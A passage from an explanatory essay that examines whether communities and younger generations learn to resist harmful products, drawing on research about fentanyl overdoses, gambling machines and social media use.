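Researchers at the University of Maryland suggest that Chinese regulations introduced in 2023 made the chemicals used to produce fentanyl scarcer (Washington Times, 2026). Dasgupta and colleagues' regional test had counted against a supply explanation, but it relied on drugs seized by police. Newer data come from the urine of people in addiction treatment, which reflects what they took. Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine*, found that between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, fentanyl concentrations fell by 38% in the Northeast, 34% in the Midwest and 65% in the South.

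In the West, concentrations fell by 59% until the third quarter of 2024 and then rose by 268%, ending about 50% above their starting level (0.41 × 3.68 = 1.5). Overdose deaths began rising in several western states in late 2024, just as concentrations began to rise. Powder, which is usually stronger, had been replacing counterfeit pills there. Concentrations are an imperfect measure of strength because they also depend on how much people take and how recently. This is still good evidence that supply has a large effect on deaths.

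The warning "One pill can kill", which parents and officials had spent years spreading, is also an example of a lesson going out of date. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, the share of fentanyl deaths in the West with evidence of counterfeit pills fell by 72%, while the share with evidence of powder rose by 74%. Tanz and colleagues now recommend warning people that powder is more potent.

*Why have overdose deaths decreased?*, by CDC researchers, proposes a different supply explanation, saturation. Switching from heroin to fentanyl is especially dangerous, and once nearly everyone has switched, the risk to each user stops rising. This fits the earlier decline in eastern states, which fentanyl reached first. But saturation alone would only make deaths level off. For deaths to fall, the number of users or the risk to each must also fall.

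#### Naloxone and treatment

Naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, went on sale without a prescription in 2023. It probably saved many lives, but it does not make anyone less likely to use fentanyl. Medication for opioid addiction reduces use, though only about a quarter of the people who could benefit receive it. Jennings notes that the CDC has not estimated how much either contributed to the fall in deaths. Both were also available in the West, so they cannot explain why deaths rose there while falling elsewhere.

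#### Depletion and avoidance by the young

*Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (2026), from the federal health statistics agency NCHS, reports that the death rate fell by 37% among people aged 15 to 24, who had the lowest rate to begin with, and by 27% among those aged 35 to 44, who had the highest. It fell by only 9% among people aged 65 and over. In percentage terms, this is the reverse of what depletion should have produced, which is the largest declines in the groups that had already lost the most people. The youngest group is also difficult to deplete because new people enter it every year.

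The larger fall among the young is consistent with avoidance, but it could also result from a weaker fentanyl supply if fentanyl causes a larger share of deaths among the young than among the old. The youngest group also contributed less to the national fall than these percentages suggest. Its death rate fell by 5 per 100,000, or roughly 2,200 deaths in a population of about 44 million, which is less than a tenth of the national fall that year.

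Young adults contributed much more to the decline in deaths over a longer period. Deaths among people under 35 fell by about 14,000 between 2021 and 2024, roughly half of the national decline. Deaths among older users did not start falling at about the same time, as they should have if fentanyl had become weaker for everyone. The difference suggests that younger people were using less or using more carefully, and that fewer of them had misused opioids as teenagers. Warnings may have contributed, but tighter prescribing may have too.

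A weaker supply best explains the rise in the West and the timing of the recent fall. Fewer young users probably made the fall larger. These figures can't show how much of young people's restraint came from knowing what opioids had done to older people.

### Do supply shocks start epidemics and new generations end them?

*A Cohort Theory of Drug-Death Epidemics* argues that drug epidemics begin when drugs suddenly become more plentiful, cheaper or stronger, and end when a warier generation replaces the one exposed to them. Its main examples are London's gin craze, both American opioid epidemics and heroin in Scotland.

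There is good evidence that the opioid epidemic began with promotion by doctors and companies. Before that, there was no great public demand for strong painkillers. Strulik cites a study which found that people became more likely to abuse opioids after they moved to counties where opioid use was common, so the differences between counties were not only due to who lived there. Some economists also blame declining opportunities for people without a degree, and Strulik's work with Volker Grossmann suggests that the epidemic needed both cheaper opioids and economic decline to reach the middle class.

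The evidence that new generations end epidemics is weaker. Parliament tightened the law on gin in 1751, just as the craze was subsiding, and the essay's main evidence for generational change is the growth of Methodism, which encouraged sobriety. New doctors were at least as important as new patients in ending the first American opioid epidemic.

The theory also does not easily explain the second American epidemic. Millennials came of age after prescription opioids had begun killing their elders, yet they died from heroin and fentanyl at higher rates. Each new drug may have been a new supply shock that restarted the process. If so, dealers can restart an epidemic whenever they find a stronger product, and new generations end it only when the supply stops changing. A sudden shortage of one drug can also shift harm to another. *An age–period–cohort–interaction analysis of meth/amphetamine‐related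 deaths in Australia* (Stronach, Dietze and colleagues, 2025) connected high methamphetamine death rates in Generation X with the heroin shortage that began in 2000.

Scotland is a better case for the theory. After the Iranian Revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, cheap, smokable heroin spread through Scottish cities, and many young people started using it. In 2021, 65% of Scottish drug-misuse deaths were among people aged 35 to 54. The average age at death had risen from 32 to 44 over about two decades. If every death had come from one group of users of the same age, the average would have risen by about 20 years. The 12-year rise suggests that this ageing group accounted for most of the deaths but that younger people were still becoming users.

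It is unclear from these figures why fewer young Scots used heroin. They may have seen what it did to older users, or preferred other drugs. By 2020, most Scottish drug deaths involved illegally made benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, often together with heroin, so part of the danger to older users was new. Even if young people learned to avoid heroin, Scotland still had the highest drug-death rate in Europe some 40 years after the heroin arrived, largely because people who had started using it in the 1980s and early 1990s were still dying.

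## Do communities adapt to gambling machines?

Communities seem to adapt to gambling machines, but slowly, and it is unclear how much of the adaptation is learning. Researchers can test for adaptation more directly with gambling than with drugs because governments know how many machines are in use. The best-known test comes from Australia and New Zealand, where pubs and clubs installed machines in large numbers. By 2006 Australia had about 200,000 machines, and Australians spent A$17.6 billion on gambling in a year, 60% of it on the machines.

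### What the two hypotheses predict

The access hypothesis predicts that problem gambling, meaning gambling that disrupts a person's finances, family or work, rises and falls in proportion to the opportunities to gamble. The adaptation hypothesis predicts that problem gambling rises when a new form of gambling arrives and later levels off or falls, even if gambling becomes easier to find.

The researchers Debi LaPlante and Howard Shaffer developed one version of the adaptation hypothesis. According to *Physical accessibility of gaming opportunity and its relationship to gaming involvement* (Vasiliadis, Jackson and colleagues, 2013), they compared gambling to a toxin and thought people develop "social immunity" through exposure. This is close to Graham's idea of antibodies. LaPlante and Shaffer predicted that problems would be more common among people who work in gambling venues, would cluster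 near new venues, and would rise sharply at first before levelling off or declining.

Several studies have confirmed that gambling workers have more gambling problems than other people. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of immunity, since the people with the most exposure should eventually become the most resistant. Vasiliadis and colleagues cite a Nevada survey that fits the idea better, in which recent arrivals had more gambling problems than long-time residents. However, people who like gambling may be more likely to move to Nevada, and some long-time residents with gambling problems may have left.

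Max Abbott, a gambling researcher in New Zealand, proposed a broader version of the adaptation hypothesis. In *The epidemiology and impact of gambling disorder and other gambling-related harm* (Abbott, 2017), adaptation includes both growing resistance among gamblers and "protective environmental changes", such as treatment services and regulation. Because this version includes both unplanned and planned adaptation, a fall in problem gambling could support it even if nobody had become warier of the machines.

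### Testing adaptation with 34 surveys

Storer, Abbott and Stubbs (2009), in *Access or adaptation?*, identified 34 surveys of problem gambling in Australia and New Zealand since 1991. They needed to combine surveys because problem gambling is rare. If a survey of 2,000 people finds a rate of 1.5%, the true rate could easily be half a percentage point higher or lower, so two surveys of the same state can differ by chance alone.

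The analysis left out two of the 34 surveys. A 1991 survey of capital cities found a rate of 6.6%, about four times the average. It covered parts of several states, so it was hard to establish how many machines were in the area. A 1996 survey in Tasmania found a rate about three times as high as other surveys there, although gambling spending showed no matching peak.

The researchers then estimated how the rate of problem gambling depended on the number of machines per adult and on the year. Each additional machine was associated with about 0.8 more problem gamblers (95% range 0.6 to 1.0). If the number of machines per adult stayed the same, the share of adults who were problem gamblers fell by 0.09 percentage points a year (range 0.04 to 0.14). According to Abbott, these two relationships explained almost three-quarters of the variation between surveys.

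In a region with 100,000 adults, a fall of 0.09 percentage points means 90 fewer problem gamblers a year. About 110 new machines would offset that by adding about 88 problem gamblers (110 × 0.8). The ends of the two ranges give from 40 to about 230 machines.

Australia had roughly 1,300 machines per 100,000 adults in 2006, so adding 110 more in a single year would be an increase of over 8%. The country's machine numbers had grown by only 9% in total since 1999. On these estimates, adaptation should have been reducing problem gambling by then, and surveys in New South Wales did suggest a fall between 1999 and 2006.

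Across all the surveys, however, problem gambling showed no clear trend over time. The decline appeared only after the researchers accounted for the number of machines. For much of the period, new machines roughly offset any adaptation, so an ordinary resident would probably not have noticed it.

The surveys did not support the other part of the adaptation hypothesis. If communities got used to machines, the thousandth machine in a town should do less harm than the hundredth. Storer and colleagues looked for this levelling off in harm and found no evidence of it. The best-fitting curve stopped rising only at one machine for every ten people, a density far higher than anywhere in either country, and its slight bend could easily have been due to chance.

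They also warned against projecting the decline into the future. Their equation implies that after 2007, a place without machines would have a negative number of problem gamblers. A rate of 0.9% falling by 0.09 percentage points a year would reach zero in ten years, which has not happened. *The prevalence of gambling and problematic gambling* (Tran, Wardle and colleagues, 2024) combined surveys published since 2010 and estimated that 0.7% of adults in Australia and New Zealand had a gambling problem.

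### Did gamblers learn, or run out of money?

Storer and colleagues offered a grimmer explanation for the decline, which they called a form of "natural selection". Problem gambling is hard to sustain because people run out of savings, lose their homes, face criminal charges or, in extreme cases, kill themselves. They are then no longer counted as problem gamblers, though the harm to their families may continue for years. If this explanation is right, the decline reflects the loss of these gamblers rather than communities learning to resist the machines.

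Some evidence supports a gentler explanation. In a study that followed regular gamblers in New Zealand for seven years, most either gambled much less often by the end or switched to other forms of gambling, mainly lotteries. They may have learned from their own losses, though that is different from one generation learning from another.

Relapse also complicates depletion, because many people who stop being problem gamblers start again. Abbott reports that about half of problem gamblers leave the category each year and others replace them. In recent studies that followed people over time, between half and two-thirds of current problem gamblers had become one in the previous 12 months, and between a third and two-thirds of those were relapsing. About 17% to 44% of current problem gamblers had therefore developed a problem for the first time in the past year. Even if no more young people started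 gambling, relapses would keep the rate of problem gambling up for some time.

The 0.09 points may also include the effects of government policy, since governments limited machine numbers, banned smoking in venues and expanded treatment during the years the surveys cover. But the estimate also treats a machine from 1992 and one from 2006 as identical. If the newer machine was harder to stop playing, people must have adapted more than the figure suggests.

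### Why newer surveys fit neither hypothesis

A later analysis pooled 41 Australian surveys from 1994 to 2015 and measured the money people lost instead of the number of machines. For each additional 1% of household income lost on machines and in casinos, problem gambling was about a third more common. This supports the access hypothesis, though the range of plausible values was wide.

The evidence for adaptation was weaker. Storer and colleagues found a decline in problem gambling over time only when they fixed the corrections for survey methods in advance. Even after those corrections, chance explained only a small part of the remaining differences between surveys. Results can depend on whether researchers interview people by telephone or in person, and on whether they ask only weekly gamblers the detailed questions. Part of the decline may therefore reflect changes in how researchers counted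 problem gamblers.

American figures have the same weakness. Turtle Talk's *New scholarship on gambling addiction confounds expectations* (2011) reports figures from Shaffer and Martin showing that 0.7% of Americans in the mid-1970s had ever been pathological gamblers, compared with 0.6% or less in 2005, despite an enormous expansion of gambling. But pathological gambling became an official psychiatric diagnosis only in 1980, so the first survey cannot have used the later criteria. Shaffer's earlier review of 120 North American studies found that gambling problems became more common over time.

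Zoglauer, Czernecka and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship Between Physical Availability of Gambling and Gambling Behaviour*, reviewed 27 studies and gave more weight to the better ones. For problem gambling, 66% of the weighted evidence supported the access hypothesis. All of the weighted evidence on the adaptation hypothesis supported it, but only four studies had results that could test it. One of these, by Storer and colleagues, had found a decline in problem gambling over time but no levelling off as the number of machines increased.

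Another of the four studies followed people in Hull, Quebec, where a casino opened in 1996. After a year they were gambling more often, but the increase faded, and gambling disorder was no more common two and four years after the opening. By then, people in Hull were more likely than people in a comparison city to say they knew someone who might have a gambling problem. Perhaps seeing the harm made them more cautious, as Musto's hypothesis would predict. But the researchers interviewed 810 people in Hull before the casino opened and only 203 four years later. If people in financial trouble were less likely to answer, the study would have missed many of those the casino harmed.

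Surveys from New Zealand, Sweden and the Australian state of Victoria fit neither hypothesis. Abbott reports that in all three places far fewer people gambled than before, but problem gambling was just as common. In Sweden and Victoria, the share of young people who gambled fell especially sharply, but problem gambling among them increased.

Many of these young people may have learned to avoid gambling, but their caution prevents little harm if they were unlikely to develop a problem anyway. Abbott suggests that poverty, other vulnerabilities and living near many venues may keep problem gambling common even when most people gamble less.

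### How machines keep people playing

On an old mechanical slot machine, the player put in a coin, pulled a lever and waited for three reels to stop. Electronic machines replaced the lever with a button and accept banknotes, so a player can start a new game every few seconds without reaching for more money. Since a machine keeps a share of all the money bet on it, playing faster increases losses. If a machine keeps 10% on average and each game costs $1, someone who plays once every 30 seconds will lose about $12 an hour, while someone who plays every five seconds will lose about $72.

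Designers can also make losing feel less like losing. A computer chooses the result of each game before the reels stop, so designers can make winning symbols land just above or below the line more often than they would on a mechanical reel. These near misses look encouraging but pay nothing. Newer machines let people bet on many lines at once. Someone who bets one cent on each of 20 lines and wins eight cents has lost 12 cents, but the machine may play the same music and flash the same lights as it does for a real win.

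The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll found that many regular players in Las Vegas played to stay in what they called the machine zone, where they stopped noticing time, money and other people, rather than to win. A warning that the casino always wins may deter someone who hopes to get rich, but it is less useful to a player who wants to be absorbed and may already know this.

Companies have strong reasons to keep machines this way. Abbott cites an estimate that problem gamblers provide as much as 40% of machine revenue in Australia. He lists ways to make machines less harmful, including slower games, fewer near misses, smaller bets and compulsory breaks. But he observes that governments, which also earn money from gambling, tend to choose the measures least likely to work.

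Gambling problems are also easier to hide than a crack habit. A teenager can walk past a pub full of machines without knowing which players are in debt, and families who know may keep the debt private. Later generations therefore have less chance to learn by watching earlier ones.

### What happened when governments restricted machines?

In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines, many of them in shopping centres, grocery stores and bus stations. As more people sought help for gambling problems, the government decided to transfer the machines from more than 100 private operators to the state gambling company. The operators fought the decision in court and lost. Norway stopped machines from accepting banknotes in July 2006 and removed the machines a year later.

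From 2009 the state company introduced replacement machines, about a fifth as many as before. Players needed a personal card, which let the company enforce a limit on losses. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) used surveys of about 28,000 people to estimate how many Norwegians took part in each kind of gambling in a year.

| Type of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
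|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Machines outside bingo halls | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Games in bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino, bingo and similar games | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

The share of people playing machines fell by 17 percentage points, while the other categories initially rose by less than one point each. Most people who lost access to the machines evidently did not replace them with something similar. The surveys had low response rates (about one in ten in June 2010), but that is unlikely to explain such a large and sudden fall.

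Engebø and colleagues cite a study that interviewed 1,293 adults before and after the removal and found that problem gambling had also declined. According to *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, teenagers reported fewer gambling problems after the earlier ban on banknotes, and the share who gambled at least 80 times a year fell about three times as much as the share who gambled at least 20 times. The banknote ban was a small obstacle, but it seems to have had the largest effect on the heaviest players, even though they had learned nothing new about the machines.

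People who already had gambling problems were more likely to switch to other forms of gambling. *Using the Synthetic Control Method* describes a study of Norwegians in treatment for gambling, who played machines less after the removal but bet more on sports and online. The benefits for the adult population were also modest in the long run. Pallesen, Mentzoni and colleagues (2023) found in *Omfang av penge- og dataspillproblemer i Norge 2022* that 0.6% of Norwegians aged 16 to 74 were problem gamblers. Gambling problems were less common than in 2019, but somewhat more common than in surveys from 1997 and 2002.

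Smaller or temporary restrictions have had mixed results. When South Dakota shut down its machines for three months, far fewer people sought treatment for gambling. The number rose again once the machines came back, though not to its earlier level. South Australia removed 2,168 machines permanently, but gambling revenue increased. Only 7.5% of 400 gamblers surveyed said they had changed their gambling as a result. Players can easily move to another machine if a venue removes only a few, so the estimate of 0.8 problem gamblers per machine is a poor guide to what a small cut would achieve.

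Britain instead cut the maximum bet on terminals in its betting shops from £100 to £2 in April 2019. Customers could bet on roulette every 20 seconds on these terminals. On a wheel with one zero, the shop keeps an average of 1/37 of the money bet, so someone betting the maximum on every spin would have lost about £490 an hour before the cut (180 × £100 ÷ 37) and about £10 an hour after it.

These terminals were a reasonable target. In *Causal inference methods in gambling research*, James, Kim and colleagues (2023) used nine British surveys from 2007 to 2018 to compare people who took part in each type of gambling with similar people who did not. Online gambling and machines, including betting terminals, were much more strongly associated with problem gambling than lotteries were.

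But those surveys ended before the cut, so they cannot show whether it reduced problem gambling. Britain's official gambling survey has since changed its methods, so directly comparing earlier and later years is misleading. Players could also switch to slot games on the same terminals. These already had a £2 limit, but each game lasted only a few seconds, so players could lose much more in an hour than on roulette at the new £2 limit.

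### Did experience with machines protect people from online gambling?

Online gambling should be a good test of whether a lesson about one product carries over to the next. An online slot game works much like a machine in a pub, but people can play it alone, at any hour, on a phone. Tran and colleagues found that 5.5% of adults gambled online in studies conducted before 2016, and 10.0% in those after 2020. Among people who played online slots or casino games, 15.8% had a gambling problem, compared with between 8% and 9% for gambling machines and sports betting, and 2% for lotteries.

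Norwegians had recently experienced slot machines and a national debate about the harm they caused, yet the share who played online casino, bingo and similar games rose from 0.7% in 2005–2007 to 5.6% in 2014–2018. The state company began offering such games in 2014, with compulsory loss limits, to draw players away from foreign sites. The share of Norwegians using foreign sites hardly changed, so the policy may have worked as intended, but the total still grew. Even then, less than a third as many Norwegians played these online games as had played the old machines.

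This is weak evidence about learning because many other things changed at the same time. A better test would compare how quickly online gambling spread in places with and without a long history of gambling machines. That comparison is difficult because the same websites are available almost everywhere, which is partly why Zoglauer and colleagues left internet gambling out of their review.

#### Norwegian teenagers

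Norwegian teenagers provide the strongest evidence of restraint. *Ungdomsundersøkelse om penge og dataspillproblemer i Norge 2025* (Pallesen, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 8,793 young people aged 12 to 17. It found that 18.8% had gambled in the past year, compared with 64.3% in a similar survey 15 years earlier. The earlier survey came after Norway removed its slot machines, so the removal cannot directly explain the fall.

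Gambling problems also became less common, falling from about 12% of all teenagers to 7.1%. But gambling itself fell much faster, so the share of teenage gamblers who had a problem rose from about 19% in the earlier survey to about 38% in 2025. Pallesen and colleagues found that more teenagers were playing high-risk games such as online casinos. As in Sweden and Victoria, most young people did not gamble, but those who did were at greater risk than before.

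Some teenagers who would once have gambled may have found similar excitement elsewhere. In the 2025 survey, 44.9% of boys had bought loot boxes, packages with unknown contents sold inside video games, while 27.7% had gambled. About one boy in ten reported at least one sign of a problem with loot boxes. A teenager who has learned to avoid casinos may not recognise a loot box as the same kind of product.

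#### Young men

In the Norwegian survey, 11.7% of boys had a gambling problem, compared with 2.2% of girls. The Norwegian government's action plan, *Handlingsplan mot speleproblem 2026–2029*, cites figures from the state gambling company that show some increase in problem gambling since 2022, especially among young men. But the increase may be slowing. The national regulator, Lotteritilsynet, reports in *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026) that the share of the company's customers whose play showed high risk did not change in 2025. Among those playing casino-style games, it rose only from 6.5% to 6.7%.

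Calls for help have grown much faster. First-time conversations about gambling on Norway's national helpline rose from 439 in 2024 to 630 in 2025, according to Hjelpelinjen's *Hjelpelinja 2025* (2026). Online casino games accounted for almost all of the increase. The rise could mean that more people were in trouble, but also that more of them recognised the problem and knew where to call.

*New GSGB data*, from a charity called Gambling with Lives that campaigns for stricter rules, cites Britain's official gambling survey. In that survey, 10.2% of people aged 18 to 24 who gambled met the threshold for problem gambling, far more than in any other age group. These young people grew up in a country that had spent years arguing about betting terminals. But people take more risks at that age, so the figure does not show that they are more vulnerable than earlier cohorts were at the same age.

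*Changes in sports gambling behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic in Canada* describes sports bettors as overwhelmingly men aged 18 to 34. Bettors used to have to wait until a match ended to find out whether they had won. They can now bet during a match, including on small events within it, which the study identifies as especially risky. These bets give sports betting some of the speed of a gambling machine, so someone who thinks of machines as the dangerous form of gambling may not notice how similar a betting app has become.

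Young gamblers seem willing to accept limits. In the 2022 Norwegian survey, younger people were more positive than older ones about tools such as loss limits, and more likely to have used them. People with gambling problems were also more positive than other gamblers. But only about 20% of all gamblers had ever set themselves a low loss limit, so most would go without one if limits were voluntary. In 2025 Britain introduced a compulsory maximum bet on online slots of £5 a game for most adults and £2 for people aged 18 to 24.

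## Are young people learning to resist social media?

American teenagers increasingly think social media is bad for people their age, and more of them say they have cut back, but most still use it every day. Researchers disagree about how much harm social media does, unlike with cigarettes or opioids. If the harm is small, continued use does not necessarily mean that teenagers have failed to learn to resist harmful technologies.

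### Is there a harm to learn about?

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case for serious harm in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). In a national household survey, about 12% of American girls aged 12 to 17 had an episode of major depression in 2010, and about 29% in 2021. Haidt blamed smartphones and social media, which spread among teenagers in the early 2010s, and argued that they reduce children's sleep, attention and time with friends. Teenagers' mental health also worsened in other English-speaking countries, which is evidence against purely American causes.

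The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that hundreds of researchers had looked for effects this large and had mostly found small, mixed or no associations. She argued that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more, which would produce a correlation even if social media harmed nobody. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, and that wearing glasses was more strongly linked to low well-being. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that this analysis grouped social media with television and averaged the results for girls and boys. When they looked only at girls' social media use, they put the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.2, which would explain 2% to 4% of the variation.

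*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the evidence is correlational. Experiments are better at separating cause from effect, and the largest ones have found small benefits from quitting. In 2018 a team led by the economist Hunt Allcott paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and the users' well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move someone from the middle of the population past about four people in every 100. A similar experiment with about 35,000 people before the 2020 election found gains of 0.06 standard deviations for quitting Facebook and 0.04 for quitting Instagram.

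Smaller experiments have had conflicting results. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 of them and found an average effect of about 0.09, which could easily have been due to chance. Haidt and the researcher Zach Rausch replied that many of these experiments lasted a week or less, so they may have measured the discomfort of withdrawal rather than the benefits of quitting.

In these experiments, each person quit while most of their friends stayed, so the results cannot show what would happen if a whole school or town gave up social media. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin came closer to measuring the effect on a whole community by using the staggered arrival of Facebook at American colleges between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook reached their college, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. But Facebook was then a website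 that students mostly visited on computers, so the result may not apply to the apps teenagers use now.

Social media therefore probably does some harm. The average effect seems to be small, but some people could still be severely harmed. In British data, Orben and colleagues found that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at certain ages: 11 to 13 for girls, 14 to 15 for boys, and 19 for both.

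Effects like these are very hard to learn about by watching older users. A teenager in Manhattan in 1990 could see what crack had done to a neighbour, but teenagers today see older siblings who use social media for hours a day and mostly seem fine. If a sibling becomes depressed, social media is only one of many possible causes.

### Have people always worried about new media?

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Orben opened a 2020 paper with this example and argued that such panics recur in a cycle. A new technology becomes popular with the young, adults become alarmed, and politicians ask scientists whether it is harmful. The scientists have no theory from the previous technology to build on, so they start again. Before they reach an answer, a newer technology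 arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

People stopped worrying about radio, but that does not show it was harmless. They may have adapted to it or moved on to television. People often cite such past panics as evidence that today's worries are overblown, but deBoer (2025) argues in *Sometimes Things Get Worse* that earlier fears do not make present ones unfounded, and considers the panic about television justified. Cigarettes also show that an old worry can be correct.

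In the blog post *Cultural endosymbionts*, wyclif argues that society and a new medium change each other until they can coexist. Novels competed with sermons and Bible reading, and critics had good reason to see them as a threat. Novels later became part of high culture because writers such as Jane Austen produced serious work and society's idea of an education changed to include novels. On this account, worries about new media look foolish in hindsight partly because people acted on them. But the process has losers as well as winners, and wyclif thinks it can take decades or centuries.

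Orben's cycle is a reason to doubt that such adaptation will keep up with new media. If researchers start again with every new medium, society learns little about media in general, and researchers tend to reach conclusions about each one after teenagers have moved on.

### What do teenagers say, and do they use it less?

The Pew Research Center surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2022 and again in late 2024, and published the second set of results in 2025.

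| View of social media | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly negative for people their age | 32% | 48% |
| Mostly negative for them personally | 9% | 14% |
| They spend too much time on it | 36% | 45% |

Teenagers' attitudes changed a good deal in two years, and the share who said they had cut back on social media rose from 39% in 2023 to 44% in 2024. But teenagers were more than three times as likely to think social media harmed their peers as to think it harmed them personally. Someone who believes a product mainly hurts other people has little reason to give it up. Teenagers may also have picked up these views from adults, since the second survey came a few months after Haidt's book and during a wave of news coverage.

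Many teenagers have switched from Facebook to other platforms. In Pew's 2014–15 survey, 71% used Facebook, and by 2025 about three in ten did. By then 68% used TikTok, which had not launched at the time of the first survey. There is little sign that teenagers left Facebook because of what it had done to older users. The share who said they were online almost constantly rose from 24% in 2014–15 to 46% in 2024, then fell to about 40% in 2025.

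Time spent on social media may have peaked. In 2025 John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* analysed surveys by the research company GWI of about 250,000 people aged 16 and over in more than 50 countries. Respondents spent an average of two hours and 20 minutes a day on social media at the end of 2024, almost 10% less than in 2022. The fall was largest among teenagers and people in their twenties. This is consistent with the young learning fastest, but they had also been the heaviest users and so had the most time to cut. Use was still rising in North America, although American teenagers had become much more critical of social media.

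A fall in social media use across many age groups looks partly like a period effect, a change that affects people of all ages at the same time. Some people may have returned to other activities after the pandemic, or moved their time to streaming, games or AI chatbots. The surveys also rely on people's own estimates, which are often inaccurate, and people who have become embarrassed about scrolling may report less of it.

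Social media is only about 20 years old, too short a time to compare generations fully. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and people who were 13 that year are now about 33, so few of them have teenage children yet. Researchers can compare 15-year-olds in 2026 with 15-year-olds in 2012, but they cannot yet see how decades of use affect people, or whether parents who grew up with social media will raise children who avoid it. So far, teenagers seem to have learned mostly from their own use, their friends and the news, and little from earlier generations.

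### Why knowing may not be enough

Many people who think they use social media too much continue anyway. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tested two explanations for this, habit and lack of self-control. In the experiment, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that tracked their phone use.

To test whether social media use is habit-forming, the researchers paid some participants to use social media and a few similar apps less for three weeks. These participants cut their use by nearly an hour a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps about 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group. This suggests that use in one week affects use in the next, since otherwise it should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

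To test for self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues let other participants set daily limits on their own future use, without paying them to do so. People with perfect self-control would not need such limits. Participants who could set them used the apps about 22 minutes less per day. The researchers then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use.

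The participants were also partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how present use builds a habit. Better information could help with both. But the popularity of the limits shows that many people already knew they would use their phones more than they wanted to, and another warning would help them little. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) recommends that policymakers help users act on their own long-run preferences instead.

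The estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use is based on adults and depends on the model. People may choose some of the other 69% only because everyone else is on social media.

### The collective trap

A person can sensibly use a product while wishing that it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this among more than 1,000 American college students by asking about three situations:

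- The student alone would deactivate TikTok for four weeks, while everyone else kept using it. The average user wanted $59 to do this.
- The other participating students at the same university would deactivate too, and the researchers again asked what the student would need to be paid to join them. The average fell to $40, because TikTok is worth less when fewer friends use it.
- The student would choose whether all participating students, including the student, should deactivate. The average user would pay $28 to make this happen.

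The corresponding figures for Instagram were $47, $36 and $10. Students without an account would pay even more for everyone else to leave, an average of $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

The first and third TikTok answers together show how the trap works. The table shows how well off the average user is compared with having no participating students on TikTok.

| The student's choice | Others use TikTok | Nobody uses TikTok |
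|---|---|---|
| Use TikTok | −$28 | |
| Do not use TikTok | −$87 | $0 |

If the student quit TikTok while others kept using it, they would be $59 worse off. Staying is therefore the better choice, even though the student would be $28 better off if everyone left. The most common reason students gave for staying was fear of missing out.

The second answer helps explain why a voluntary pact might fail. Even if the other participants had left, the average user would still want $40 to stay away, so many would be tempted to return. But some of that value may come from friends at other universities, and would probably shrink if they left too.

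Students differed widely around these averages. On this measure, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users would be better off without the platform, while many others valued it. The students' answers had financial consequences only if researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants thought there was about a 45% chance of this for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely were more eager for everyone to leave the platform, which suggests that the estimates are conservative. Students asked the same questions about map apps wanted to keep them, so they were not simply hostile to technology.

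Someone who knows exactly what social media does may still use it, because quitting alone means losing contact with friends. Cigarettes had some social pull too, but a smoker could quit and still meet friends who smoked. Continued use of social media therefore doesn't show that young people have failed to learn. If teenagers are trapped in this way, those who have learned about the harm may support a rule that applies to everyone before they reduce their own use.

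### How the product changed

When today's young adults joined social media as children, it was mostly a way to see what friends had posted. Instagram showed posts in the order they appeared until 2016, when it began ranking them by how likely each user was to care about them. TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018, filled its main feed with short videos from strangers. Its software uses what each person watches, skips and replays to find videos that hold their attention, even if none of their friends use the app. Instagram copied the format in 2020, and YouTube soon followed.

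By 2025, Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends, down from 22% and 11% two years earlier. Meta, which owns both apps, produced these figures in an antitrust case. deBoer quotes the writer Matthew Yglesias, who calls most of what people now watch on these apps "just media".

Many of the lessons people learned about social media were about an older version of it. Schools and parents taught children not to post embarrassing pictures, bully classmates or compare themselves with friends' flattering photographs. A teenager can follow all of this advice and still lose three hours a day to videos from strangers. Similarly, cautious smokers switched to light cigarettes, which were no safer.

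The change may also have weakened the collective trap. People who mostly watch strangers' posts lose less contact with friends by quitting, although they may still miss the jokes and trends everyone at school is discussing. If the trap is weaker, self-control problems would explain a larger share of use. However, Bursztyn and colleagues found a stronger trap on TikTok than on Instagram, so social pressure evidently does not depend on seeing friends' posts.

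### School phone bans

A school can partly solve the collective problem by taking everyone's phone away at once. More than 30 American states had restricted phones in schools by the end of 2025, and several countries have national bans.

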